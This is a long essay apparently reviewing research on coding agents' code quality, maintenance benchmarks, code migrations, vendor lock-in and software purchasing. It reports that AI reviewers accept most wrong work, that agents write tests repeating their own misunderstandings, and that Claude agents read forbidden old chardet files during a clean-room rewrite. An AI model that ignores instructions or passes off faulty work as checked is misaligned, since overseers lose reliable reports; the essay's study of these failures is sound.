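In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) ran code-checking tools on the code before and after 302,579 commits that credited an AI tool, in 6,299 GitHub projects. The commits introduced 484,366 issues. Of these, 89.3% were "code smells" (patterns that make code harder to read or change), 6.0% were likely errors and 4.7% were security weaknesses. About 23% of the issues they could track were still present in the latest version of the project.

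Most of the commits (91%) introduced no issues. Together, the commits removed 439,817 code smells, slightly more than the 432,748 they added. But they added more security weaknesses and likely errors than they removed, with about 1.5 security weaknesses added for each one removed. Liu and colleagues didn't compare these commits with human-written ones, because developers can use AI without leaving a trace. It's unclear, then, whether people working without AI would have done better.

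A count of warnings is also a poor measure of cost, since it gives trivial and serious issues equal weight. In one project, Claude left a variable unused, and the maintainer removed it the next day. In another, the coding agent Devin used a variable that did not exist, so the program failed whenever it reached that line, and the repair took 42 days. Some warnings are also wrong. Two of the researchers checked 99 issues by hand and judged about 14% to be false alarms. The tools also miss many expensive mistakes. For example, an invoicing program that applies the wrong tax rate may produce no warnings because the code is well formed.

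*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) matched 806 projects that adopted Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, with 1,380 similar projects that had not. Adopters added three to five times as many lines of code in the first month, but this gain was gone after two months. Warnings rose by 30%, and complexity, a score for how hard a program's branches and loops are to follow, rose by 42%. Both increases lasted.

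Much of the increase reflects larger programs. After accounting for size and other changes in the projects, He and colleagues found no clear effect of Cursor on warnings, but complexity was still about 9% higher. Projects with more warnings and complexity later added less code, which is consistent with the idea of technical debt.

This effect is too weak to explain why the speed gain disappeared so quickly. The researchers estimate that complexity would have had to rise about threefold to cancel the gain. They think many developers may have tried Cursor, become frustrated and stopped using it. Half of the projects had three contributors or fewer, and the data end in August 2025, so the result may not apply to large teams or newer agents.

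Other researchers have measured how long AI-written code stays in a project before someone changes it, and their results conflict. To find out why, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, analysed the same 854,139 lines of code in 88 ways. Code from agents that a developer supervises, mostly Copilot, tended to stay unchanged for longer than human code. For Devin, which works more independently, the result depended on the method. Many analyses showed that its code changed sooner than human code, but most of these differences disappeared when the researchers accounted for the fact that lines in the same project often change together.

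Lifespan doesn't measure cost either, because code may stay unchanged when it works well, when nobody uses it, or when people are afraid to change it. Rahman and colleagues found that people made most of the later changes to agent-written code, however they counted the changes. This agrees with what Sawada and colleagues found for whole files.

### When agents change AI-written code

If agents take over more of the maintenance, it matters less whether people like the code and more whether the next agent can work with it. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test for this, SWE-Maintain, with 100 sequences of three changes each, reconstructed from the histories of 50 Python projects.

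An agent attempts the second and third changes twice, once starting from the developers' version of the earlier changes and once from its own. The task and the hidden tests are the same, so a consistent difference must come from the code the agent inherits. The researchers ran five coding systems, including Claude Code, with two models each, which gave 1,996 pairs of attempts.

Agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks when they started from their own earlier code than when they started from the developers' code (interval 4.1 to 7.2). When features from earlier tasks also had to keep working, the agents' success rate was 33.6% on the developers' code and 19.6% on their own.

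The gap came from mistakes the agents had already made. In 68% of cases, the inherited code failed tests from earlier tasks, and only 1.9% of those attempts ended with every test passing. When the inherited code passed all the earlier tests, agents succeeded 56.6% of the time on their own code and 54.3% of the time on the developers' code, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Pan and colleagues describe one case in which an agent's mistake carried over to its next task. The agent had to make a library accept a piece of text as input, but it lost the line endings when it split the text into lines, so the hidden tests failed. The next task needed a similar step, and the agent reused its faulty method and failed again. It solved the second task when it started from the developers' code.

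Code that passes its initial tests can still cause failures in later tasks. In another case, an agent had to make a scheduling library work with Python 3. It fixed only the lines that the task used, while the developer fixed the whole file. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next one. But a later task involved code that relied on the wider fix, and the agent's version failed eight of ten tests. Such cases were not common enough to put agent-written code at a disadvantage overall.

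An earlier experiment did find one. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, removed the contents of functions from real programs and had agents rewrite them. They kept only the rewrites that passed all the existing tests. Each agent then made a further change, starting from either its own rewrite or the original code.

Agents did worse on their own rewrites in 12 of 16 comparisons, by up to 13.1 points. The average drop was 8.2 points for reorganising code and 4.1 for fixing bugs. Standard complexity measures mostly did not explain the difference. Small differences in how the code checked inputs and handled errors predicted it better, and the existing tests had not caught them.

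Patel and colleagues tested older models, such as Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, and ran each attempt only once. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, made a similar comparison with eleven newer models. When the earlier code had passed its tests, agents did about 1 point worse on agent-written code than on human-written code. The largest gap was 3.6 points, for Claude Opus 5, and the gap for the newer Opus 5.5 was 0.6 points. The gap between agent-written and human-written code did not clearly widen when the agent had written 14 earlier changes instead of 4. With current models, later agents seem to do only slightly worse on agent-written code, as long as that code works.

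### Untidy code

Agents' code gets messier as they add to it. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 36 programming problems, split into 196 steps in total, and let them decide how to organise the code. In 77% of runs, more of the program's complexity ended up in functions that were already complicated. In 75.5% of runs, a growing share of the code was repetitive or needlessly wordy.

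The agents' code was 2.3 times as wordy as the code in 473 open-source Python projects, and the share of its complexity found in complicated functions was twice as high. Telling agents to write clean code made their initial code tidier but did not slow its decline in quality.

The average cost of a step rose by a factor of 2.2 from the beginning to the end of a problem. Some of this increase probably came from the programs getting larger, so Orlanski and colleagues can't attribute all of it to untidy code. No agent solved any problem completely. The best one passed every test on 14.8% of the steps, although this score is harsh because a single early failure can make all the later steps fail.

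SWE-CI (Chen et al.) found that agents are better at making code look tidy than at keeping it simple. On tasks that the models solved, 15 of the 20 models followed formatting and naming conventions better than the human developers, but all 20 did worse than the developers on a maintainability index that penalises complexity. At a quick look, agent-written code may therefore seem easier to change than it is.

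It isn't clear how much untidy code adds to maintenance costs. In SWE-Maintain, neither the size nor the complexity of an agent's earlier change predicted when it would hinder the next task, but a sequence of three tasks may be too short for the effect to appear. Untidy code may also hinder people more than agents. If a firm needs a developer only when its agents get stuck, that developer may have to understand thousands of lines of code that nobody has read.

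### Agents left alone

Cuadron and Gupta's BOBA-Bench tests how agents maintain a program without human supervision. It consists of 280 chains of 20 requests each, drawn from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. An agent handles each request in a new conversation, starting from the code it left after the previous one. Hidden tests check the program after every request, but the agent never learns the results.

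At the end of the chain, the program has to pass every hidden test. The ten agents achieved this in 51% of chains on average, and the best, Claude Opus 5.5, in 67%. Fewer than 40% of chains had no failure at any step. The same agents complete about 95% of requests when they get one at a time and each starts from working code.

For nine of the ten models, the most common cause of failure was breaking something unrelated to the request. Agents also left out parts of a request or got the logic wrong. They wrote and ran their own tests before reporting a request as done, but this barely reduced the risk of a mistake. An agent that misunderstands a request can easily write a test that repeats the misunderstanding, so its faulty code passes.

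BOBA-Bench does not show how agents compare with people, because the researchers kept only chains in which the developers' own code passed every test. The developers therefore score 100% by design. A person given the same 20 written requests and no chance to ask questions would make mistakes too. The projects are also small, typically starting with about 400 lines of code, and all the tasks are in Python. Agents may do worse on a large business system, or better in a project with a thorough set of tests that they can run.

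### How small failure rates add up

A failure rate of a few per cent sounds tolerable, but it adds up over a long series of changes. If an agent fails a share *p* of requests and the failures are independent, then:

*Chance that n requests in a row go well = (1 − p)^n*

| Failure rate per request | 20 requests | 50 requests | 100 requests |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5% | 90% | 78% | 61% |
| 1% | 82% | 61% | 37% |
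| 3% | 54% | 22% | 5% |
| 6% | 29% | 5% | 0.2% |

In BOBA-Bench, agents failed about 3 to 6% of requests when no earlier request had failed. At those rates, the formula gives 29 to 54% of 20-request chains finishing without a failure. The actual shares were 56% for the best agent and 28% for the worst.

If a firm has an agent make one change a week to a program it built for itself, a 3% failure rate gives it about a one-in-five chance of getting through a year without a hidden mistake. The real chance may be somewhat better, because failures tend to cluster in difficult programs. On their first attempt, all ten agents completed the same 16% of chains, and none completed a different 16%.

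A mistake also makes later mistakes more likely. Agents failed the next request about twice as often when the code was already broken as when it worked. This is partly because hard requests tend to follow one another, but agents still failed the same requests 9 to 19 percentage points less often when they started from the developers' code. Without any feedback, agents eventually got only 14 to 33% of the failed tests to pass.

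### Checking becomes the scarce input

Cuadron and Gupta tested whether a second agent can check the first one's work. They had models review finished work, half of which was wrong, and the models judged it correctly 53% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The Claude, GLM and Kimi models accepted 77 to 95% of the wrong work. The GPT models were stricter, but they also rejected 41 to 58% of the correct work.

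The best reviewer, Opus 5.5, accepted 77% of the wrong work and rejected 8% of the correct work. If it reviewed 1,000 changes, 40 of them wrong, it would reject about 9 of the wrong ones and 75 of the correct ones. A developer would have to go through 84 rejected changes to find 9 mistakes, and the other 31 mistakes would still get through.

Outside feedback helped more. Agents completed 59% of chains instead of 51% when they were told only that verification had failed and given one chance to repair the work. The gain ranged from 1 to 22 percentage points depending on the model. After a successful repair, agents handled the next request as well as if they had never made the mistake. But repairs sometimes broke other things, and about two in five chains still ended with a failing test.

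The person checking doesn't need to understand the code to give this kind of feedback. An office manager can report that the booking page no longer saves appointments. More detail helps, though. In a test with two models, naming the failing tests once achieved about as much as repeating the bare message three times. Rare mistaken complaints did little harm, and rejecting one correct result in ten lowered the completion rate by at most 2 points.

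Good tests can do some of the checking automatically. In a side experiment, Cuadron and Gupta left the developers' tests for earlier requests in the project, where the agents could run them. For the two models with reliable results, success on the next request rose by 4 to 5 points from about 94%, eliminating more than half of the failures. Part of the gain may come from names and conventions that the tests revealed. If tests cut an agent's failure rate from 6% to 2%, all 20 requests in a chain would succeed 67% of the time instead of 29%.

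Agents can make maintenance much cheaper even when people have to check every change. Suppose a change takes a developer three hours by hand. With an agent, the developer spends 30 minutes checking the result, and 6% of changes then need three hours of repair. That averages 41 minutes per change, which saves 77% of the developer's time, not counting the cost of running the agent.

The saving is smaller if checking requires a good understanding of the program. By SWEBOK's estimate, gaining that understanding would take 90 minutes, half of the original three hours. If the person checking needs all 90 minutes, the average change takes about 101 minutes and the saving falls to 44%, slightly less than the 50% cut in upkeep that Shore asks for.

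In both versions of the example, most of the remaining time goes into checking, so a faster or cheaper agent would save little more. Checking is a bottleneck here, just as review is for releases. Tests, clear requirements and people who know what the program should do therefore become more valuable.

### Newer models

The table shows how six of the models did in BOBA-Bench. The failure rate per request is calculated from the observed share of chains without a failure, using the formula above.

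| Model | Chains completed | Chains without a failure | Failure rate per request | Wrong work accepted in review | Correct work rejected in review |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 28% | 6.3% | 95% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 62% | 51% | 3.4% | 89% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 56% | 2.9% | 77% | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45% | 33% | 5.4% | 55% | 42% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50% | 38% | 4.8% | 42% | 57% |
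| GPT-6 Astra | 53% | 39% | 4.6% | 40% | 58% |

The failure rate per request fell by more than half between Anthropic's Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, and Opus 5.5, released in September. Most of the improvement came with Opus 5 in July, so these three models don't establish a steady pace. OpenAI's models improved more slowly.

The Claude models also got better at responding to criticism. When told that verification had failed, Opus 4.8 repaired 36% of the newly failing tests and Opus 5.5 repaired 60%. Reviewing improved less. Opus 5.5 catches more wrong work than Opus 4.8 but still misses most of it. The newer GPT models are no more accurate than the older ones, because they reject more correct work as well as more incorrect work.

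SWE-CI, whose tasks cover an average of 233 days of a project's history, also showed progress. Chen and colleagues found that newer models always scored higher than older ones from the same company. By March 2026, two Claude Opus models avoided any regressions in more than half of the tasks, while most of the 20 models did so in fewer than a quarter.

Newer models show no clear trend towards tidier code. In SlopCodeBench, the share of programs' complexity found in complicated functions fell from 73% for GPT-5.2 Codex to 49% for GPT-5.5, but rose from 70% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 76% for Claude Opus 4.7.

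If coding agents make fewer mistakes, firms will not be able to check much less at first, because nobody knows in advance which changes contain the mistakes. A check is worth making if the failure rate multiplied by the cost of a missed mistake is greater than the cost of the check. Suppose a check takes 30 minutes and catches every mistake, and a missed mistake leads to 10 hours of extra work later. At a failure rate of 6%, checking avoids an average of 36 minutes of later work per change, which is more than the check takes. At 3% it avoids only 18 minutes, and the firm would do better to check only its riskier changes.

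In a payroll system, where a missed mistake might take 100 hours to fix, checking every change would be worthwhile until the failure rate fell below 0.5%, less than a fifth of Opus 5.5's rate. Better models should therefore make upkeep cheap for small internal tools well before the systems a business depends on.

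## Whether it gets easier to leave a software product

A firm that can maintain its own program cheaply still has to leave the product it uses now. Coding agents have made it much cheaper to convert the code a customer has written around the old product. They help less with the other barriers to leaving, which are data the vendor controls, staff habits, contracts and network effects. Firms that rely on agents also become somewhat dependent on the companies that run the AI models and on the tools the agents pick.

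### What a vendor can charge a customer who is stuck

In the 1980s the economist Paul Klemperer showed that switching costs give vendors some monopoly power over their existing customers, even when rivals sell an identical product. A customer will pay more than the rival's price as long as the extra is less than the cost of switching.

Suppose a firm expects to need an order-management system for three more years, and switching to an equally good rival would cost $120,000. That is about $3,300 a month over the three years, so the current vendor can charge up to that much more than the rival before the firm would save money by switching. The table breaks down the $120,000 using invented figures and shows what happens if agents cut the cost of converting the firm's own code by three quarters.

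| Cost of moving | Before agents | With agents |
|---|---:|---:|
| Converting the firm's reports, scripts and extensions | $80,000 | $20,000 |
| Moving and checking data | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Retraining staff | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| Running both systems for a while | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| **Total** | **$120,000** | **$60,000** |
| Highest extra charge per month over three years | $3,333 | $1,667 |

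The firm gains from the lower limit on what the vendor can charge extra, even if it stays. But if agents converted the code for free, the other $40,000 in switching costs would still let the vendor charge about $1,100 a month extra.

The limit also depends on how long the customer will need the product. If switching costs $60,000, a firm that needs the product for only one more year would accept paying up to $5,000 a month extra, because it has so little time to recover that cost. A firm that needs it for ten more years would leave if the extra charge exceeded $500 a month.

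In their 1999 book *Information Rules*, Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian also count what a rival spends to win the customer as part of the cost of switching, since the rival may pay for some of the move. Agents could be more useful to the rival than to the customer, because a rival that wins fifty customers from the same vendor can write most of the conversion code once and adapt it for each customer.

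Customers who are already locked in probably have the most to gain. In a 2007 survey of the theory, Joseph Farrell and Klemperer describe vendors that attract new customers with low prices and recover the money later. If agents shrink the premium that vendors can charge locked-in customers, vendors have less reason to offer new customers a discount.

### What keeps customers in place

Agents affect some sources of lock-in much more than others.

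| Source | Why leaving is costly | What agents can do |
|---|---|---|
| Code | The customer's own additions run only on the old product | Rewrite most of them, if someone checks the result |
| Data | The vendor holds the records, often in its own format | Convert a full copy, but only once the customer has one |
| Integrations | Other systems expect the old product | Write new connections, if both sides allow access |
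| Staff habits | People know the old screens and procedures | Imitate the screens; people still have to learn the differences |
| Contracts | The customer must pay until the term ends | Almost nothing |
| Network effects | Partners and colleagues use the same product | Almost nothing |

Klotz considers lock-in especially deep for large business systems that firms run themselves, such as those of SAP and Oracle. Firms have spent heavily on setting up these systems and training staff to use them, and have often arranged their work around them. Agents may rewrite a firm's additions to such a system in weeks, but its purchasing department may take a year to get used to a new system.

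### Companies' accounts of converting code

Most of the measured evidence concerns code. One of the largest documented cases is Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, which Anthropic bought in December 2025. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, had AI agents translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust. According to a guide by Anthropic, the agents produced a million lines in less than two weeks, and the AI use would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. The new version passed all of Bun's existing tests before it replaced the old one. Nineteen regressions appeared afterward, and the team has fixed them.

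Anthropic says that a million-line migration used to cost $3 million to $4 million over four years. Sumner's estimate for Bun was lower, at a year's work for a small team. Neither figure comes from a measured comparison, and the $165,000 excludes staff time. Sumner discloses in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that he works at Anthropic and used a pre-release version of its Claude Fable 5 model.

People made many of the decisions, though they did little of the translating. Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Zig patterns in Rust, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*. The agents then tried the resulting rules on three files, which revealed two serious problems that would otherwise have spread across 1,448 files. When reviewing agents kept finding the same mistake, the fix was to change the rule and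 regenerate the affected files.

The project also had an unusually good way to check the result, because Bun's tests were in a third language, TypeScript, and could run against both versions. Mike Krieger, who leads another team at Anthropic, had no such tests when he moved an internal tool from Python to 165,000 lines of TypeScript over a weekend. Instead, he compared the old and new versions in seven realistic scenarios. Claude then wrote more tests and ran them over four nights, which exposed small faults that the scenarios had missed.

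Other companies report similar savings. Anthropic's *Wiz migrates a 50,000-line codebase with Claude Code, achieving 2x performance gains* describes a security company that converted its code in about 20 hours, a job it had expected to take two to three months. Anthropic's *Spotify cuts migration time by 90% with Claude Agent SDK* covers a series of smaller updates across many programs. An agent makes each change and runs the tests, then a person reviews the change.

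People often do the last part of a conversion themselves. Augment Code, which sells AI coding tools, lists several earlier projects that combined AI with other automation. Airbnb's developers finished about 100 files by hand after automation had handled 97%, Slack reported manual work on 20%, and people wrote roughly a quarter of the changes at Google.

These accounts come mostly from sellers of AI tools, who have good reason to publish successes but not abandoned attempts. Still, they suggest that firms are starting conversions they could not have afforded before. In one of Anthropic's customer stories, a Korean construction company wanted to replace a 20-year-old project-management system. Conventional development would have taken at least twice the time and money the company had, so the project would not have started without agents.

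### An independent test

Alves, Politowski and Montandon (2026) give a less favorable picture in *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents*. They studied a system for managing shopping malls written in Visual Basic 6, which Microsoft discontinued in 2008. The system's owner, which sells it to more than 200 clients, has all the source code but is stuck on an obsolete platform.

The researchers chose 12 features, about 36,000 lines in total. For each one, they gave Claude Code the old code, written instructions and a template for the new program in C#. The agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, could revise its work any number of times, but nobody gave it feedback. Alves, who maintains the old system, had listed 331 business rules and database operations that the new versions should reproduce.

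| Complexity | Features | Rules and operations reproduced | Average time | Average AI cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Low | 6 | 92% | 2 min 48 s | $1.66 |
| Medium | 4 | 81% | 6 min 42 s | $4.97 |
| High | 2 | 47% | 7 min 38 s | $10.23 |

Overall, the agent reproduced 70% of the rules and operations in about an hour, for $50. Of the 100 failures, only six were steps the agent had implemented wrongly. It had left out the other 94, including 42 that belonged to neighbouring functions such as reports and data imports.

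Missing steps are dangerous because the rest of the program may work perfectly. The old system could hold a purchase request until a manager with the right authority approved it, and it emailed that manager. The new version saved the request but never sent the email or waited for approval. An employee testing the purchase screen might notice nothing wrong.

The agent did best when the business rules were clear and in one place in the old code. It tended to miss rules buried in the code behind buttons and forms, even though it had those files. For this reason, it preserved over 90% of the business rules in three of the four medium-complexity features, but only 67% in a simple feature for managing brand names.

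Bun's developers had a newer model, thousands of tests and repeated rounds of correction, so the two cases don't show which mattered most. Alves and colleagues cite earlier work in which human feedback made converted code match the original significantly better. A firm converting its own system will probably spend much more on finding the missing 30% than on the AI.

The test also didn't involve moving data, which is one of the hardest parts of leaving a vendor. The researchers deliberately kept the same database to avoid this, but a customer leaving a rented product usually has to move everything.

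### COBOL and IBM

The sharpest market reaction concerned COBOL, a programming language from 1959 that many banks, insurers and governments still use, often on IBM mainframe computers. On 23 February 2026, Anthropic promised in a post, *COBOL Modernization with AI* (2026), to shorten COBOL modernization projects from years to quarters. IBM's shares fell 13.2% that day, their largest daily drop since October 2000 (Thomas, *IBM posts steepest daily drop since 2000*, 2026).

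Anthropic argues that understanding old COBOL programs costs more than rewriting them. Many of the programmers who wrote them have retired, and the documentation is out of date. An agent can read all the code, trace how data moves through it and describe what each part does. Engineers still decide what to convert first, how the new system should work and whether the tests are good enough. Anthropic gives no measured example of a whole system being converted this way.

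Translation itself seems to work fairly well. In *COBOL-Coder* (2026), the best model tested, OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-120B, translated COBOL into correct Java on the first attempt in about 90% of cases. Two much smaller models trained specially for COBOL scored 81% and 84%. From Java to COBOL, the best result was 35%, and most models produced nothing that compiled.

Critics replied that translation was never the main obstacle. Matt Brasier, an analyst at Gartner, told VentureBeat that the technical problem had been solved for some time and that projects stalled because they cost a lot and returned little. Amazon and Google had already offered AI translation tools for years. IBM replied, in ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Code can help streamline 'cost-prohibitive' COBOL modernization*, that moving code does not reproduce decades of integration between hardware and software. Engineers interviewed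 for IT Brew's *Can COBOL'ers collab with Claude Code?* (2026) likewise pointed to how a system handles heavy use, recovers from failures and connects to other systems.

Brasier's point is compatible with Anthropic's. If high costs are the obstacle, an agent that makes the analysis much cheaper should help. But a bank can leave COBOL without leaving IBM, because mainframes also run Java, and IBM sells its own AI tool for translating COBOL into Java. The fall in IBM's shares is therefore weak evidence of how many customers will leave its mainframes.

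### Imitating a whole product

Agents could also make leaving easier by helping rivals produce close substitutes. If the substitute opens the old product's files and has similar menus, the customer spends less on data conversion and retraining.

In an extreme example, the developers of the Craft suite started 12 open-source applications between 30 September and 7 October 2026 as alternatives to products including Photoshop, Premiere Pro, Word, Excel and AutoCAD. Malo and colleagues count 2,633,601 lines of code and 30,928 test functions after 12 days of public development. At least 61% of the commits credit an AI tool, most often Claude Opus 5.5. Outside the project, 2,075 people reported problems or requested features, and 876 proposed code.

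In their own roadmaps, the developers rate the applications a median of 50% ready for real work. Nine are at the alpha stage and three are earlier. Press coverage was mostly mixed or sceptical, and mentioned missing features and heavy memory use. The remaining half of the work may well take much longer than 12 days, since it probably includes support for many of the unusual files and rarely used functions that professionals depend on.

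Narrower products already face more substitutes. Malo and colleagues searched for open-source alternatives to 12 commercial products and found up to 575, a third of them created after February 2025. All six alternatives to Screen Studio, a screen recorder, were created after that month. The researchers matched some projects to products by keyword, so some may not be real alternatives, and the count does not show whether any customer switched.

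### When an AI rewrite is a copy

In 2012, in a dispute over the statistics software SAS, the EU's highest court ruled that copyright on a program does not cover its functions or the format of its data files. A rival may therefore write a program that does the same job, but it may not copy the code.

Companies have traditionally used a "clean room" to show that they did not copy the original code. One team studies the original program and writes a description of it. A second team, which has never seen the original code, writes the new program from that description. Using an AI model to write the new program complicates this because the model's training data may include the original code.

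The best-known dispute concerns chardet, a Python library that detects how text is encoded. Mark Pilgrim released it in 2006 under the LGPL, a copyleft licence, which requires anyone who distributes a modified version to keep it under the same licence. In March 2026 the current maintainer, Dan Blanchard, released a new version, rewritten with Claude, under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. The new version kept the old name and commands, so programs could switch to it with little or no change.

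Pilgrim objected that Blanchard had no right to change the licence, because the maintainers knew the original code too well to claim a clean room and using an AI tool gave them no additional rights (Corbet, 2026, *The relicensing of chardet*). Blanchard replied that a clean room is only one way to produce independent code, and that what mattered was the result.

Blanchard later published a detailed account of the five-day rewrite. He had told Claude to start from an empty project and not to use the old code, but its agents read old files in three sessions. In the most serious case, they read a 567-line file after the new detection code was finished. Claude could also describe much of the old design from memory, with some errors, because chardet was in its training data.

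A plagiarism checker measured an average similarity of 0.04% between the new version and the previous one. Earlier consecutive versions had mostly been more than 80% similar. Blanchard also found that no line of Pilgrim's code remained.

Low similarity doesn't settle the question, since a novel translated into another language shares almost no words with the original but is still based on it. Corbet makes the same point about translating chardet into another programming language. But Richard Fontana, who co-wrote version 3 of the LGPL, saw no basis so far for requiring the new version to stay under the LGPL. In a comment quoted by Willison (2026), Fontana wrote that nobody had identified protected material from the earlier version in the new one.

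Corbet expected the new licence to stand unless Pilgrim went to court. If rewriting code with AI removes its licence, many more people may do it. That would hurt companies that publish code under a copyleft licence and sell exemptions to customers who don't want to follow its terms.

A firm replacing a rented product has usually never seen the vendor's code, so its main legal risks are copying the vendor's artwork or documentation and breaking its contract, which may restrict copying or reverse engineering.

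### Vendors' replies and the law

Vendors can respond by strengthening the kinds of lock-in that agents don't affect, for example by adding AI features that adapt to each customer. A sales assistant that has learned from three years of a firm's corrections is more useful than a new one, and the firm may have no way to keep that learning if it switches vendors.

Vendors can also restrict access to data. In May 2025 the workplace messaging service Slack changed its terms to stop outside companies' apps from exporting messages in bulk. It also limited new commercial apps outside its marketplace to one request a minute for message histories, with at most 15 messages per request. At that rate, copying a million messages takes more than six weeks. Slack exempted apps that customers build for themselves, so the rule restricts a rival's tools more than a customer's own agent.

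Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has given customers of cloud services, including SaaS, the right to switch vendors after no more than two months' notice. The vendor must normally complete the move within 30 days and provide the customer's data in a format that other programs can read. From January 2027 it may not charge for the switch itself.

Under the Data Act, a vendor can still charge a penalty for ending a fixed-term contract early, and it does not have to hand over its trade secrets. But the Act covers data and contracts, the areas where agents can do least without the vendor's cooperation. For example, an agent can convert ten years of invoices only if the customer can get them.

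### Depending on AI providers

A firm that builds its own software with AI agents owns the program but pays a provider each time it uses the agents to change it, an arrangement Klotz calls "hybrid". If the provider raises its prices, every later change becomes more expensive. The provider may also see the firm's code, requirements and business rules.

Klotz considers this lock-in weaker than the usual kind, because the code stays with the firm and several providers offer similar models. Some evidence supports this. Developers keep many of their standing instructions for agents in files called AGENTS.md, which agents from several companies recognise. Malo and colleagues count about 1.1 million of these files on GitHub, and about 870,000 that use Claude's own file name. Both kinds are plain text, so developers can easily adapt them for another agent.

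But providers are not fully interchangeable. Going by the failure rates in BOBA-Bench, a firm that switched from Claude Opus 5.5 to GPT-6 Astra to save money could have to fix over 50% more mistakes. A firm that stays with one provider also faces risks, because it may have to retest its work with a new model when the provider retires an old one, and the newest model can cost more. Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much per unit of text as Opus 4.8, according to Lushbinary, a software firm that sells code migrations.

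A firm can avoid some of this by running an open model on its own machines. Klotz points out that such models are less capable than the best commercial ones and tend to get improvements later.

The dependence is greatest when nobody at the firm understands the program any more. The firm can then choose between providers, but it still needs at least one.

### Tools that agents choose

When a developer asks an agent to add payments or a database without naming a product, the agent chooses one. Amplifying, a research firm that also sells its tests to makers of software tools, has measured these choices. Ong and Vikati (2026), in *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, gave Claude Code 2,430 requests that named no product, across three models, four small new projects and 20 categories of tool.

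In some categories, Claude Code nearly always made the same choice. It picked Stripe for payments in 91% of the answers that named a main choice, and GitHub Actions for automated testing and release in 94%. Redux, a well-known library for web applications, was never its first choice. The researchers can't tell whether Claude favours the better tools or the ones that appeared most often in its training data. This fits Batikas's finding that Copilot mostly helped packages that were already widely used.

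Incidental details can change the choice of tool. Amplifying found that the same requests led to different tools when written in Chinese instead of English.

Claude Code also often wrote its own code instead of using an existing tool, and did so more with newer models. In Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses*, custom code made up 11% of choices for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 21% for Fable 5. The increase was largest for caching (storing frequently used data for quick access), where custom code rose from 0% of choices with Sonnet 4.5 to 57% with Fable 5.

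Custom code frees the firm from a supplier but gives it more to maintain. The choice may not be permanent, though. About a third of Fable 5's custom builds included the name of a product that could replace them later. For custom caches, that product was always Redis, a widely used data store. In one case, the agent wrote its own login system because the commercial service required an account that only a person could open.

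If the agent keeps the code that connects to a tool in one small part of the program, as Fable 5 often did, replacing the tool later should be fairly easy. This helps less with a service such as Stripe, which also holds customers' payment details. The firm could be stuck with the agent's first choice for years, even if the code takes only an afternoon to change.

An agent's maker may also have an interest in which tools the agent chooses. In a comparison by Amplifying, Claude Code most often chose Bun to run JavaScript (63%), while OpenAI's Codex most often chose Node.js (50%). Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, owns Bun. This doesn't show that Anthropic steered the choice, and the tested Claude model's training data ends in August 2025, before Anthropic bought Bun. But customers would find such steering hard to detect, because either tool may be a reasonable choice. Firms that care which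 supplier they depend on can name it in the agent's instructions.

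## Whether companies are buying less software

Companies do not yet seem to be buying less software overall. Packaged software has taken a growing share of software spending, and the largest vendors' revenue is still rising. But in one large survey, about a third of respondents at organisations using AI said their organisation had skipped at least one purchase because it could build the software itself. The spending and revenue figures could miss an early shift, because customers will probably replace small tools first and those with long contracts cannot leave immediately.

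### What buyers and developers report

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries, conducted for the consulting firm McKinsey in May and June 2026. Of respondents at organisations using AI, 32% said their organisation had decided at least once against buying a software product or feature because it could build one in-house with coding agents. Nearly nine in ten respondents work for an organisation that uses AI, so the share for the whole sample would be about 28% if none of the other organisations had done this.

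The survey counts a firm whether it skipped one purchase or many, so the 32% figure doesn't show how many sales vendors lost. Suppose 100 firms each consider 50 software purchases a year. If 32 of them skip one purchase each, vendors lose 32 of 5,000 potential sales, or about 0.6%. If the same 32 firms skip ten each, vendors lose about 6%. The survey also doesn't record what the skipped products cost or whether the firms still use the versions they built themselves.

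Many of the skipped products were probably small. Only about a fifth of respondents said their organisation was using coding agents at scale, so some organisations must have skipped a purchase while still trying agents out.

The differences between industries only partly match the expectation that regulated firms will keep buying software. The share was 41% in technology, 19% in insurance and 17% in the public sector, but it was also 39% among healthcare providers and insurers and 36% among financial institutions. These firms may still be cautious about critical systems, since a bank can build a reporting tool without touching its core accounts. Some groups are also very small, with 40 respondents in insurance and 47 in healthcare.

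Nearly half of the 92 respondents who credited AI with a large effect on profits said their organisation had skipped a software purchase, compared with 31% of the rest. The group is small, and people who are enthusiastic about AI may be more likely to report both large effects on profits and skipped purchases. An EY (2026) survey of at least 500 senior US executives also found many organisations developing custom software, although most of the executives were reconsidering their approach to AI because of its running costs.

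Malo and colleagues report results from 13,338 developers in Stack Overflow's 2026 survey who build software in-house. Most said they write small scripts (77.3%) or internal tools for their team (63.0%). Only 18.6%, or about 2,500 people, said they were replacing paid vendors.

The 32% and the 18.6% can't be compared, because the first describes organisations and the second describes developers. Suppose ten firms each have 20 developers who build in-house, and 36 of these 200 developers (18%) are replacing a vendor. Those 36 could all work at two of the firms or be spread across all ten, so the share of firms replacing a vendor could be anywhere from 20% to 100%.

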